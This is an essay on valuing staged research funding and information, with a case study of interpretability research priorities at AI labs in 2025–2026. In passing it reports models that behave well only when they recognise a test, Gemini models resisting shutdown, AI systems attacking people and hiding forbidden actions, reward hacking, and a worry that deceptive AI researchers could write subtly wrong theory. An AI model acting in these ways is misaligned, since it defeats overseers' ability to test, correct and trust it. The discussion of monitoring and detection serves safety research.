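Suppose agenda C's mathematicians propose a pilot that costs 1 unit, followed by a second stage that costs 10 and completes the theory. The theory has a 10% chance of success, and success would be worth 80 units. A foundation that commits to both stages at once can expect

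0.1 × 80 − 11 = −3

units, so it should turn the proposal down.

It should accept if it can see the pilot's results before deciding about the second stage, and if those results are informative enough. A perfectly informative pilot would reveal whether the theory is going to succeed. The foundation would then pay for completion only in the one case in ten where it is, which is worth

0.1 × (80 − 10) − 1 = 6.

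A real pilot will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the theory would succeed. It will then be encouraging in 26% of cases: 8% in which the theory would succeed and 18% in which it would fail. The foundation pays for completion in all of them and can expect

0.08 × 80 − 0.26 × 10 − 1 = 2.8.

After an encouraging pilot, the theory still has only a 31% chance of being right, but finishing the project is worth the cost at any chance above 12.5%. If the pilot is right with probability q, the expected gain from running it is 16q − 10, so a pilot that is right less than 62.5% of the time isn't worth running.

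Option value is the value of being able to stop, continue or switch after learning more. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Here the 80% pilot's information is worth 3.8 units before subtracting its cost, because the foundation would otherwise decline the proposal and get nothing. A foundation that had already signed a contract for both stages couldn't use the information, and the right to stop would be worth nothing if no results arrived before the second stage.

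Pilots also take time. If waiting for the results delays the theory and lowers its value to 50, the expected gain falls from 2.8 to 0.4, and at a value of 45 it disappears. If the theory is worth nothing after a deadline, the pilot is worth running unless the wait adds more than a 44% chance of missing that deadline.

### What the staff still have to forecast

Staging partly replaces a forecast of the final payoff with a forecast of how informative the early results will be. At a 10% chance of success, committing at once makes sense if success is worth at least 110 units. With the 80% pilot, that threshold falls to 45. The staff still need an estimate of the payoff, but it can be rougher.

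They also need a rough idea of the theory's chance of success, because a pilot is most useful when the decision is close. The table keeps the 80% pilot and the payoff of 80:

| Chance of success before the pilot | Commit at once | Run the pilot, then decide | Gain over the better of committing and declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −9.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10% | −3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 14% | 0.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
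| 20% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |

The pilot wouldn't change the foundation's decision at 2%, where even an encouraging result wouldn't justify the second stage, or at 40%, where even a discouraging result wouldn't rule it out.

A funder who can't settle on one probability can still calculate the pilot's value for each probability she considers possible. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, calls the resulting range an envelope. If C's chance is between 2% and 20%, the pilot's net value is between −1.0 and 5.0, so whether it is worth running depends on a probability the staff don't know. The value peaks when C's chance is just under 14%, not at either end of the range. Iskandar shows that the value of perfect information can also peak inside the range.

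A funder who is free to stop can benefit from some kinds of uncertainty. A project with the same costs as C that is certain to produce 8 units has the same average output as C, and neither is worth committing to. Staging doesn't help the certain project, because a pilot would provide no new information, but C is worth 6 with a perfect pilot. This partly answers Karnofsky's correction, which marks down estimates the staff are unsure of. A funder who can stop cheaply has some reason to reconsider a project that the correction ranked lower, provided that early results would resolve the uncertainty.

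### Early signs in an unsettled field

Agenda A's engineers can test a rough monitor early, but Agenda C's mathematicians have no equivalent early test. After a year, the mathematicians might show that a proposed definition of an agent gives sensible answers for a thermostat, a bacterium and a chess program, or that it implies something surprising that turns out to be true.

Agreement between independent definitions would be a stronger sign. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed very different definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, and Turing showed that the two covered the same functions. Many logicians took this as evidence that both men had found the right concept. Agreement between two groups of agent theorists would be weaker evidence if they had drawn on the same sources, such as the same blog posts.

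Slow progress in a pilot is hard to interpret. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes a common pattern in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. If theories develop the same way, a pilot covers the slow early part, when a theory that will work looks much like one that won't.

Suppose C has a 20% chance of success, and pilots are discouraging for half of the theories that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail. After a discouraging pilot, C still has a 13.5% chance of success, which is above the 12.5% needed to justify continuing, so the foundation should carry on. Stopping after every discouraging pilot would be worth 4.4 units, less than the 5 from committing at the start.

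Early results can also be reported too favorably, because the people who report on a pilot usually want the money for the second stage. If C's mathematicians presented half of their discouraging results as encouraging, the original 80% pilot would be worth −0.1 instead of 2.8. The foundation could pay an outside referee up to 2.8 units for an honest report.

Teams may also start with the part they know how to do. Suppose C's 10% chance consists of a 50% chance of finding a satisfactory definition and a 20% chance that a theory built on it would apply to real AI systems. A pilot that settled the first question would be worth

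0.5 × (0.2 × 80 − 10) − 1 = 2

units, while one that settled the second would be worth

0.2 × (0.5 × 80 − 10) − 1 = 5.

So the pilot should test the most doubtful step first, if it can be tested early. That may not be possible for C, because it is hard to check whether a theory applies to real systems before there is a definition to build it on.

### Milestones at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy, has funded risky energy research in stages since 2009. Its program directors meet each research team every quarter and rate the project's progress. As the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains, green means that a project is meeting its milestones and yellow that it has missed some but can recover. Red means that it has missed major ones and may not recover. Across all projects and quarters, 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. They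 changed from one quarter to the next as follows:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project's rating predicts its rating the next quarter quite well, but its rating a year later much less well. If these rates applied every quarter regardless of a project's history, a project rated red today would have a 26% chance of being red a year later and a 28% chance of being green. Its real chance of recovery was probably lower, because projects that ARPA-E canceled while they were red have no later ratings. A green rating may also reflect an easier target, since ARPA-E added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects.

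ARPA-E had no fixed rule for stopping projects. Some were rated red for several quarters in a row, then recovered and ran to the end. The agency canceled 25 projects early, 22 of which were rated red at the end. That was 6% or 11% of completed projects, depending on which of the National Academies' two counts is used (440 or 234). Extensions were more common than cuts, and the average project gained $0.2 million and half a year.

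Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied these changes in *Know when to fold ’em*, using the agency's internal data. Staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or whose budgets they had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

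This is encouraging evidence that the program directors were cutting the right projects, but it isn't conclusive. The cuts may have caused some of the missing results by disrupting the projects, and nobody knows what the projects would have produced with their full budgets. The outcomes are also short-term, so cutting a project that would have produced results ten years later counts as correct.

ARPA-E could stop projects, and it also seems to have taken more risk at the start. About half of its projects had reviewer scores too low to win funding under a simple ranking. Among applications with the same average score, program directors were more likely to choose the ones that reviewers disagreed about. That preference makes sense for a funder that can stop projects, if early work can settle what the reviewers disagree about. The National Academies found no sign that the low-scoring projects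 did worse, but too few projects had been completed for a proper statistical test.

Good early results didn't reliably lead to good later ones for clean-energy start-ups with ARPA-E awards. In *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) found that these start-ups had a strong advantage in innovation over every comparison group. They also did better in business than start-ups whose applications ARPA-E had rejected, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups, so a funder who used patents to predict commercial success would have expected too much.

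A second National Academies review came out in August 2026. Its press release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), says that companies with awards had more patents and follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants, but ARPA-E may simply have picked companies that were already better. The review also urges the agency to do more to share lessons from projects that missed their milestones. This is good advice for any funder who pays for pilots, because a failed pilot that nobody hears about informs only one funder's decision.

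The 2017 review and the two papers on project management aren't independent, because Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the 2017 committee and Azoulay and Fuchs were members of it.

ARPA-E's method also depends on having something to measure. One program's target, for example, was a battery that could store electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues say the approach needs goals and sub-goals with trackable progress, and is poorly suited to basic research. They doubt it would work for the US BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how much of the human brain scientists understand. Agenda A easily meets this requirement, agenda C doesn't, and agenda B is somewhere in between.

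Close supervision could even harm work like C. Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets its scientists change direction freely. Those scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose federal grants had predefined aims. The economist Gustavo Manso argues that exploration requires tolerance of early failure and a long time horizon, whereas strict termination rules suit incremental improvements. If the foundation funds C at all, it should probably use a few long stages and accept learning about failures later than ARPA-E would.

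### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person with exact probabilities never lowers her expected value by collecting free information before she decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners.

The proof is short. Whatever a program officer learns, she can still take the action she would have taken without it. So after each possible result, her best action is at least as good, by her updated probabilities, as her original choice. Averaging over all the possible results gives

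average of the best expected value after each result ≥ best expected value beforehand.

The two sides are equal if her original choice would still be best whatever the result. This was true of the 40% theory, whose pilot could not change the foundation's decision.

The theorem is about averages, so an officer may still learn something true but misleading and do worse than if she had stayed ignorant. The theorem also has conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists them and credits the people who showed what happens when each one fails. Jack Hirshleifer, for instance, showed in 1971 that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it. This is a concern for agenda C, whose published theorems might help somebody build more capable systems. Gathering information can also do harm that is easy to miss. If C's mathematicians have to write monthly progress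 reports, they may choose problems that make for good reports.

Exact probabilities are another condition, and the foundation doesn't have them for C. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) gives an extreme example of what can go wrong without them. Suppose an officer knows that exactly one in ten theories like C succeeds, and has to predict whether C will. If she predicts failure, she is right 90% of the time. Then she learns whether C's mathematicians work mornings or evenings, but has no idea how that relates to success. For all she knows, everyone who works at that time of day succeeds, or nobody does, so C's chance could now be anything from 0% to 100%. If she guards against the worst case, she will toss a coin and be right half the time.

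Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities "dilation." The officer in the example could avoid the damage by deciding in advance to ignore the answer. Iskandar values information by comparing the best plan for responding to it with the best fixed action. One such plan is to take that fixed action whatever the information is, so free information can't have a negative value on this measure. The foundation can get the same protection by writing down, before the pilot starts, which results would lead it to fund the second stage.

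### Exploring close to the deadline

Information about an agenda is useful only for later decisions, and fewer of those remain as the deadline approaches. Suppose the foundation can assign its researcher to agenda A, which reliably does 1 unit of good a year, or to a new agenda, which has a 20% chance of doing 2 units a year and otherwise does nothing. A one-year trial would show whether the new agenda works.

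The trial year does 0.4 units on average, so it costs 0.6 compared with staying at A. Every later year is then worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, a gain of 0.2, because the foundation keeps the new agenda if it is good and otherwise goes back to A. The trial therefore needs three later years to pay for itself:

| Years until the deadline | Stay with A | Try the new agenda first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
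| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 23.2 |

If the staff don't know the deadline, they can use the average number of years left, as long as there is time for the trial. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away, the average is six years, and the trial is worth 0.4 units more than staying with A.

The example favors exploration by assuming that the new agenda starts doing good as soon as it succeeds. A theory of agents does no good until it is complete. If the trial of such an agenda takes one year and the remaining work takes eight, the agenda is worthless when only five years are left, even if the trial goes perfectly. But the trial might still be useful to someone making a different decision.

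### Information for people who don't fund research

The payoffs discussed so far come from research that succeeds. Research can also be useful by informing decisions about AI itself, such as whether to slow its development.

Suppose a government believes there is a 30% chance that developers will lose control of the next generation of AI systems. Losing control would cost 100 units, and slowing development would prevent this at a cost of 20. Without more information, the government should slow development, because the certain cost of 20 is lower than the expected cost of 30. If a research team could first find out whether developers would lose control, the government would slow development only when necessary, and its expected cost would fall to 0.3 × 20 = 6. The research is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14 units, even though it doesn't make any AI system safer.

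An agenda can produce this kind of payoff by failing. If B's researchers found strong evidence that nobody can explain a large network in terms a person could follow, B would have failed at its goal, but a government that had been counting on such explanations to check new systems would have good reason to reconsider that plan. An estimate that multiplies the value of success by the chance of success leaves out this payoff.

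The research is worth 14 units only if the government acts on what it learns. If there is only a 10% chance that it will, the research is worth 1.4 units. Almost any research can be described as informative, so researchers who defend an agenda on these grounds should be able to say who would make a different decision because of it, and when.

### Handing unfinished work to AI researchers

A research agenda that people can't finish before the deadline may still be useful if AI systems can finish it. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it is therefore reasonable to prioritize work that people alone could not make practical for decades.

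If timelines are short, meaning that AI will soon become very capable, the argument goes that AI systems will take over much of alignment research and people will have to tell them what to work on. People can direct AI systems toward an agenda only as well as they already understand it themselves. Even a badly incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue. So it is worth making as much partial progress as possible in the remaining years or months. Vladimir_Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the field that agenda C belongs to, because interpretability and methods for controlling AI systems are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

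The argument holds even if a distant deadline has no significant probability, but only if the human work affects what the AI systems do. The benefit is unlikely to come from the amount of work added. Under Cotton-Barratt's prior, one more researcher-year adds 0.022 percentage points to C's chance when total effort by the deadline is 200 researcher-years. If AI labor raises that total to 6,400, an extra researcher-year adds about a thirtieth as much. Any larger benefit has to come from directing the AI labor better.

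A good direction may not be enough, though. The AI agents in the trial by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan started with the central questions of two research papers and made no substantial progress on either.

In the comments on the post, Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines do reduce the value of long-term research, "probably by a factor of 10". He agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher. His main objection was opportunity cost. If only a few years or months are left, time spent on deep theory takes away from testing current systems, monitoring them or working on policy. He also doubted that agent foundations is the right research direction, and if it isn't, handing it to AI systems might entrench bad ideas. Finally, he suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would like an argument that their work still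 matters.

The factor of ten is a guess, but it is easy to arrive at something like it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems can do this kind of research before the deadline, a 40% chance that someone then sets enough of them to work on C, and a 50% chance that people can recognize a correct theory when they get one. Together those come to 10%. (All three numbers are invented.)

Whether a tenfold cut matters depends on what else the foundation could fund. Suppose a post at C would do 20 units of good with a distant deadline, and a post at A would do 5. A tenfold cut reduces C to 2, so the post should go to A. Any cut of more than a factor of four would have the same result. Vladimir_Nesov gives a good reason to think C's value doesn't drop to zero, but that doesn't show C is the better choice.

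Commenters also disagreed about the 40% in that calculation. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the argument works only if AI agents actually pursue an agenda. He thought they probably never would if the leaders of AI companies didn't respect it, so researchers should put more effort into being credible and getting wide agreement on how their work would help. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, disagreed because he expected at least one leading company to keep selling access to nearly its best models, which would let outside researchers direct the work themselves. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies would still have most of the computing power and would spend it on their own research. Thane Ruthenis thought the companies might stop offering their most capable models to the public, for instance because the models could be used in cyberwarfare.

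C's mathematicians should learn to direct AI researchers well if Wentworth is right, and spend more time persuading people at the companies if the others are right. They could do some of both, but either would take time away from the theory.

Jurkovic also suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. This argument also relies on option value, and it favors delaying some of A's work, because a foundation that waits a year may be able to buy the same monitor for much less. Waiting is a bad idea if people need the monitor to supervise the AI systems that would build it.

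A commenter called Haiku rejected the whole approach, partly because the AI systems that would do the research are misaligned and can't be trusted. This objection is more serious for C than for A, because a deceptive AI system would find it hard to fake a monitor's score on planted misbehavior but could write a persuasive and subtly wrong theory of agents. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, argued that people should be more reluctant to hand over work that is hard to judge, because they have less reason to trust an AI researcher's good faith than a human's. If AI help will arrive soon, this commenter thought, the top priority is to have a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all.

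That would change what a mathematician hired for agenda C at the end of 2026 should do. She could write down the open problems, the approaches that have failed and why, and the tests a correct theory would have to pass, instead of trying to complete the theory. The tests are the hardest part, because the field still has no agreed way to recognize a correct theory.

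## Interpretability research as a test case, 2025 to 2026

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network fully, which would mean explaining its whole computation in terms a person could follow, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

This is agenda B's goal, and several real teams have had to decide how much effort it deserves. Between April 2025 and December 2026, they set target dates, changed their priorities and published their reasons before anyone could know whether full reverse-engineering would work.

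### Target dates

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that even on short, simple prompts its method captured only a fraction of the computation inside its model Claude. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. If 50 words took three hours and the time grew in proportion to length, 5,000 words of a modern model's reasoning would take 300 hours.

A month later, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* said Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, as quoted by Longterm Wiki. Amodei also expected interpretability to have benefits outside safety, such as helping lenders, who can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

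Nobody can judge yet whether the target has been met, and it may be hard to judge later. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, and "reliably" is as vague here as it was in the 1964 prediction about weather forecasts. A target that outsiders could check might be for auditors using interpretability tools to find, by the end of 2027, 80% of the faults a separate team has planted in a model.

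Eric Ho went further, predicting in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Ho founded Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, so he has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that high reliability might be unattainable by any method, but that interpretability could still help by catching problems other methods miss. For example, if reading a model's outputs misses 20% of problems, a weak interpretability tool misses 70%, and the misses are independent, using both leaves 14% undetected. This payoff is much smaller than Amodei's, but it is more likely to arrive in time.

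### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can understand each feature. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said it had made significant tactical errors in this work by tracking how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity instead of what people could do with them.

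Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They were good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal.

A case from Anthropic also impressed the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in the company's standard tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

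Google DeepMind moved from full reverse-engineering to proxy tasks, measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. It was disappointed by progress on reverse-engineering, and most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long, complex tasks. Newer models had also begun to misbehave in ways worth studying. The team had a ten-year horizon but particularly valued work that would be useful in two to five years, in case advanced AI came that soon.

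The team called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and didn't tell everyone to stop doing it. It argued only that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on proxy tasks. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, usually for about two weeks, before looking for a task to test what they had found. The team accepted that it might miss some breakthroughs this way, and its members disagreed about how much undirected work the field needs.

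Whether a two-week limit is a good rule depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose ten ideas in every hundred are good, and it takes 20 weeks beyond the first two to follow any idea to the end. Suppose also that one bad idea in ten looks promising after two weeks. Researchers who pursue every idea to the end spend 220 weeks for each good one they find. Researchers who drop the unpromising ones do as follows:

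| Good ideas that look promising after two weeks | Good ideas found, out of ten | Weeks of work per good idea found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 96 |
| 30% | 3 | 147 |
| 19% | 1.9 | 220 |
| 10% | 1 | 400 |

The limit saves work if more than 19% of good ideas show early promise. That seems likely for ways of suppressing a particular misbehavior and much less likely for new accounts of how neural networks compute.

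### Anthropic's turn, a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had worked mainly toward a full understanding of neural networks, but over the previous year it had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well.

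Lindsey's other reasons concern what safety staff need now. They often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. These are good reasons to do more near-term work even for someone who hasn't become more pessimistic about reverse-engineering.

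The team continued some basic science, including research on how models think and how the effects of training generalize, but no longer assumed that this science must start by taking the network apart piece by piece.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the text-translation tools. One copy of a language model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had represented a situation as a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported the finding.

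But nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given phrase, and a description may include reasoning that never took place. Lindsey says monitors that Anthropic runs on its products are now based on such tools, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Amodei's target requires only detection, so better monitors could meet it without anyone reverse-engineering a model.

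### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher speaking for himself, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025. He compares today's methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding should stay useful for longer, because a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working on a new kind of AI.

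Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and see how much the network's performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to progress to stricter ones.

Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers traced a simple behavior to a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, a circuit about 250 times smaller. The comparison overstates the improvement because his team trains new models designed to have simple circuits, while the 2022 team studied an existing model. Gao thinks the method can be extended to existing models. He concedes that full understanding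 may be impossible, but considers the payoff hard to beat.

One commenter on his post doubted that the goal makes sense, because a large network holds more detail than any person can keep in mind, and a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else to be certain about one behavior. The commenter still wanted this work in the field's portfolio because it is more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

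Another commenter argued that near-term tools are limited because developers who use a warning signal to decide which models to keep will tend to end up with models that don't set it off, including some that merely hide the problem. Understanding the problem's cause would let developers fix it directly. This commenter thought an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labor, even though few such agendas would look promising after two weeks.

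Proxy tasks compare the study of a network's internals, which takes a lot of time and resources, with easier methods such as asking the model questions. In 2026, critics of these tasks also warned that if only the score counts, teams will drop work that explains a great deal but doesn't beat the easier method. Their example of work that teams would keep was natural language autoencoders, which may be useful but give no traceable explanation.

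Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Such tests work for explanations of a particular behavior but are harder to design for a general theory of networks. Comparisons with simple methods can also go out of date. When Gemini models resisted being shut down in a test, Nanda's team found the cause just by reading the models' written reasoning and rewording the instructions. Lindsey's evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative, so tools that were less useful than reading it in 2025 may be needed later.

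### Goodfire's readable neurons

Researchers turned to tools like sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons, a network's basic units, looked unreadable. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped produce.

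He thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

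The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models, tools and standard of success all changed between the two figures. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and he calls his argument a working hypothesis.

Goodfire followed it with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Researchers also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

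Even at 95% accuracy, a description can be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a hundred, and the description is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest, only 16% of the passages it picks out would make the neuron fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behavior takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship program, tested neurons on safety tasks, which are proxy tasks of the kind Google DeepMind wanted. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled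 examples. They changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

Several researchers were unimpressed by the October essay. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays their reactions from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. All three responded before Goodfire published its measurements in November. Those measurements at least partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, because naming most of a network's neurons doesn't explain what they do together. Cammarata himself says it is an open question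 how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire reasonably hopes that automated research will speed up this work. A computer can check whether a description predicts a neuron's behavior, so AI agents can write and test descriptions with little supervision. In the earlier invented figures, agenda B's chance of success by the deadline rose from 9% to 31% when people had to do only a tenth of the work. But no computer can yet check whether thousands of accurate descriptions together explain why a model deceives its users.

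Safety staff also need to anticipate behavior nobody has seen. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this was one of the field's original aims. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situation that matters.

### How much of the ranking was evidence

The labs were much clearer about when they wanted results than about how likely they thought success was. Google DeepMind gave a horizon of about ten years but no probability that reverse-engineering would succeed, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives no probability either. Neither post includes an estimate of how much more a full explanation would be worth than a good monitor.

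The break-even method gives a rough idea of what leaving an agenda implies. In the earlier figures, another researcher-year on agenda B was a better use of money than one on agenda A only if B's success was worth more than 3.3 times A's. A team with similar figures that moves from reverse-engineering to monitoring is therefore judging the ratio to be below about 3.3. That may well be right, since monitors may prevent much of the same harm, but colleagues can't check the team's judgment unless the team states it.

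Google DeepMind's best evidence was a prediction about unfamiliar data that the team made, tested, and found to be wrong, after which it changed course. The failed prediction is strong evidence against investing heavily in sparse autoencoders, but much weaker evidence against reverse-engineering in general. If Cammarata is right, the extra network that a sparse autoencoder adds was a large part of the problem, and researchers could have studied the neurons directly.

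Ease of measurement probably mattered too. A team that judges reverse-engineering by its results on today's tasks will tend to undervalue it if most of the benefit comes at the end. This is another case of the bias toward easily stated payoffs. Gao's strictest tests have a similar problem, because a method that is halfway there and one that will never work can both score zero. The labs had good evidence for doing more near-term work, but much less for how far to cut the long-term work.

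### When two large teams move the same way

Reverse-engineering had enough researchers that some could leave. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on it in 2025. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* counted 33 papers on reverse-engineering, compared with 11 on detecting lies and deception and 9 on extracting what a model knows.

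But each departure makes the next one harder to justify. Suppose 50 of 150 researchers leave reverse-engineering for monitoring, doubling the number who work on monitors. If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher is then worth 1.5 times as much as before in reverse-engineering and half as much in monitoring. The ratio by which B beats A falls from 3.3 to 1.1. Google DeepMind could have been right to move in 2025 and Anthropic wrong to follow in 2026, even if neither team had misjudged the science. A greater need for monitors, which Lindsey describes, would raise the ratio again.

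The two decisions also weren't independent. Google DeepMind's main example was work by Lindsey's team, and both labs had seen the same methods fall short. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

The field stayed fairly diverse anyway. Gao's research at OpenAI, Goodfire's work on neurons and various academic projects took different approaches to understanding models. These groups also do near-term work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes a monitor for models that cheat to get a high score. Some of this diversity may not last. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A deal could bring more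 money to ambitious work, but it could also put two of the remaining groups under one management.

Nobody will know what the abandoned projects would have found. If Anthropic's new monitors catch a dangerous model in 2027, the older research might still have produced something better by 2030 if it had continued. If Goodfire succeeds, that won't prove Google DeepMind's team would have, because that team was using different methods. The groups that carried on are the closest comparison available, which is another reason for funders to keep supporting a few of them.

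### Results that would justify moving back

A lab can at least decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. If it thinks full understanding has a 5% chance of arriving before the deadline, and would resume work on it at 15%, it needs a result that raises its estimate that far. Such a result would have to be about 3.4 times as likely if full understanding is achievable in time as if it isn't.

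Readable neurons alone probably don't meet that standard, because a network could have them and still be too complicated to understand as a whole. If the finding is twice as likely when full understanding is achievable than when it isn't, it raises the chance that full understanding is achievable from 5% to 9.5%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to about 17%, enough for the lab to return.

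A good candidate would be a forecast of misbehavior. Researchers could use their account of a model's neurons to predict what it will do in situations unlike any they have studied, and write the predictions down before running the test. If they did clearly better than colleagues who had only the model's outputs and written reasoning, that would be hard to explain unless they had understood something important. Another candidate could be the first score above zero on Gao's strictest tests for a model that people use. Speed matters too, since an explanation that takes 300 hours to check is little use to someone deciding whether to release a model next week.

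Unlike the labs, the foundation has one post to fill and no team to redirect. The researchers who leave the labs' older projects may also be looking for work. If the foundation thinks a full explanation would be worth even twice as much as a good monitor, the labs' departure could make agenda B the better choice.
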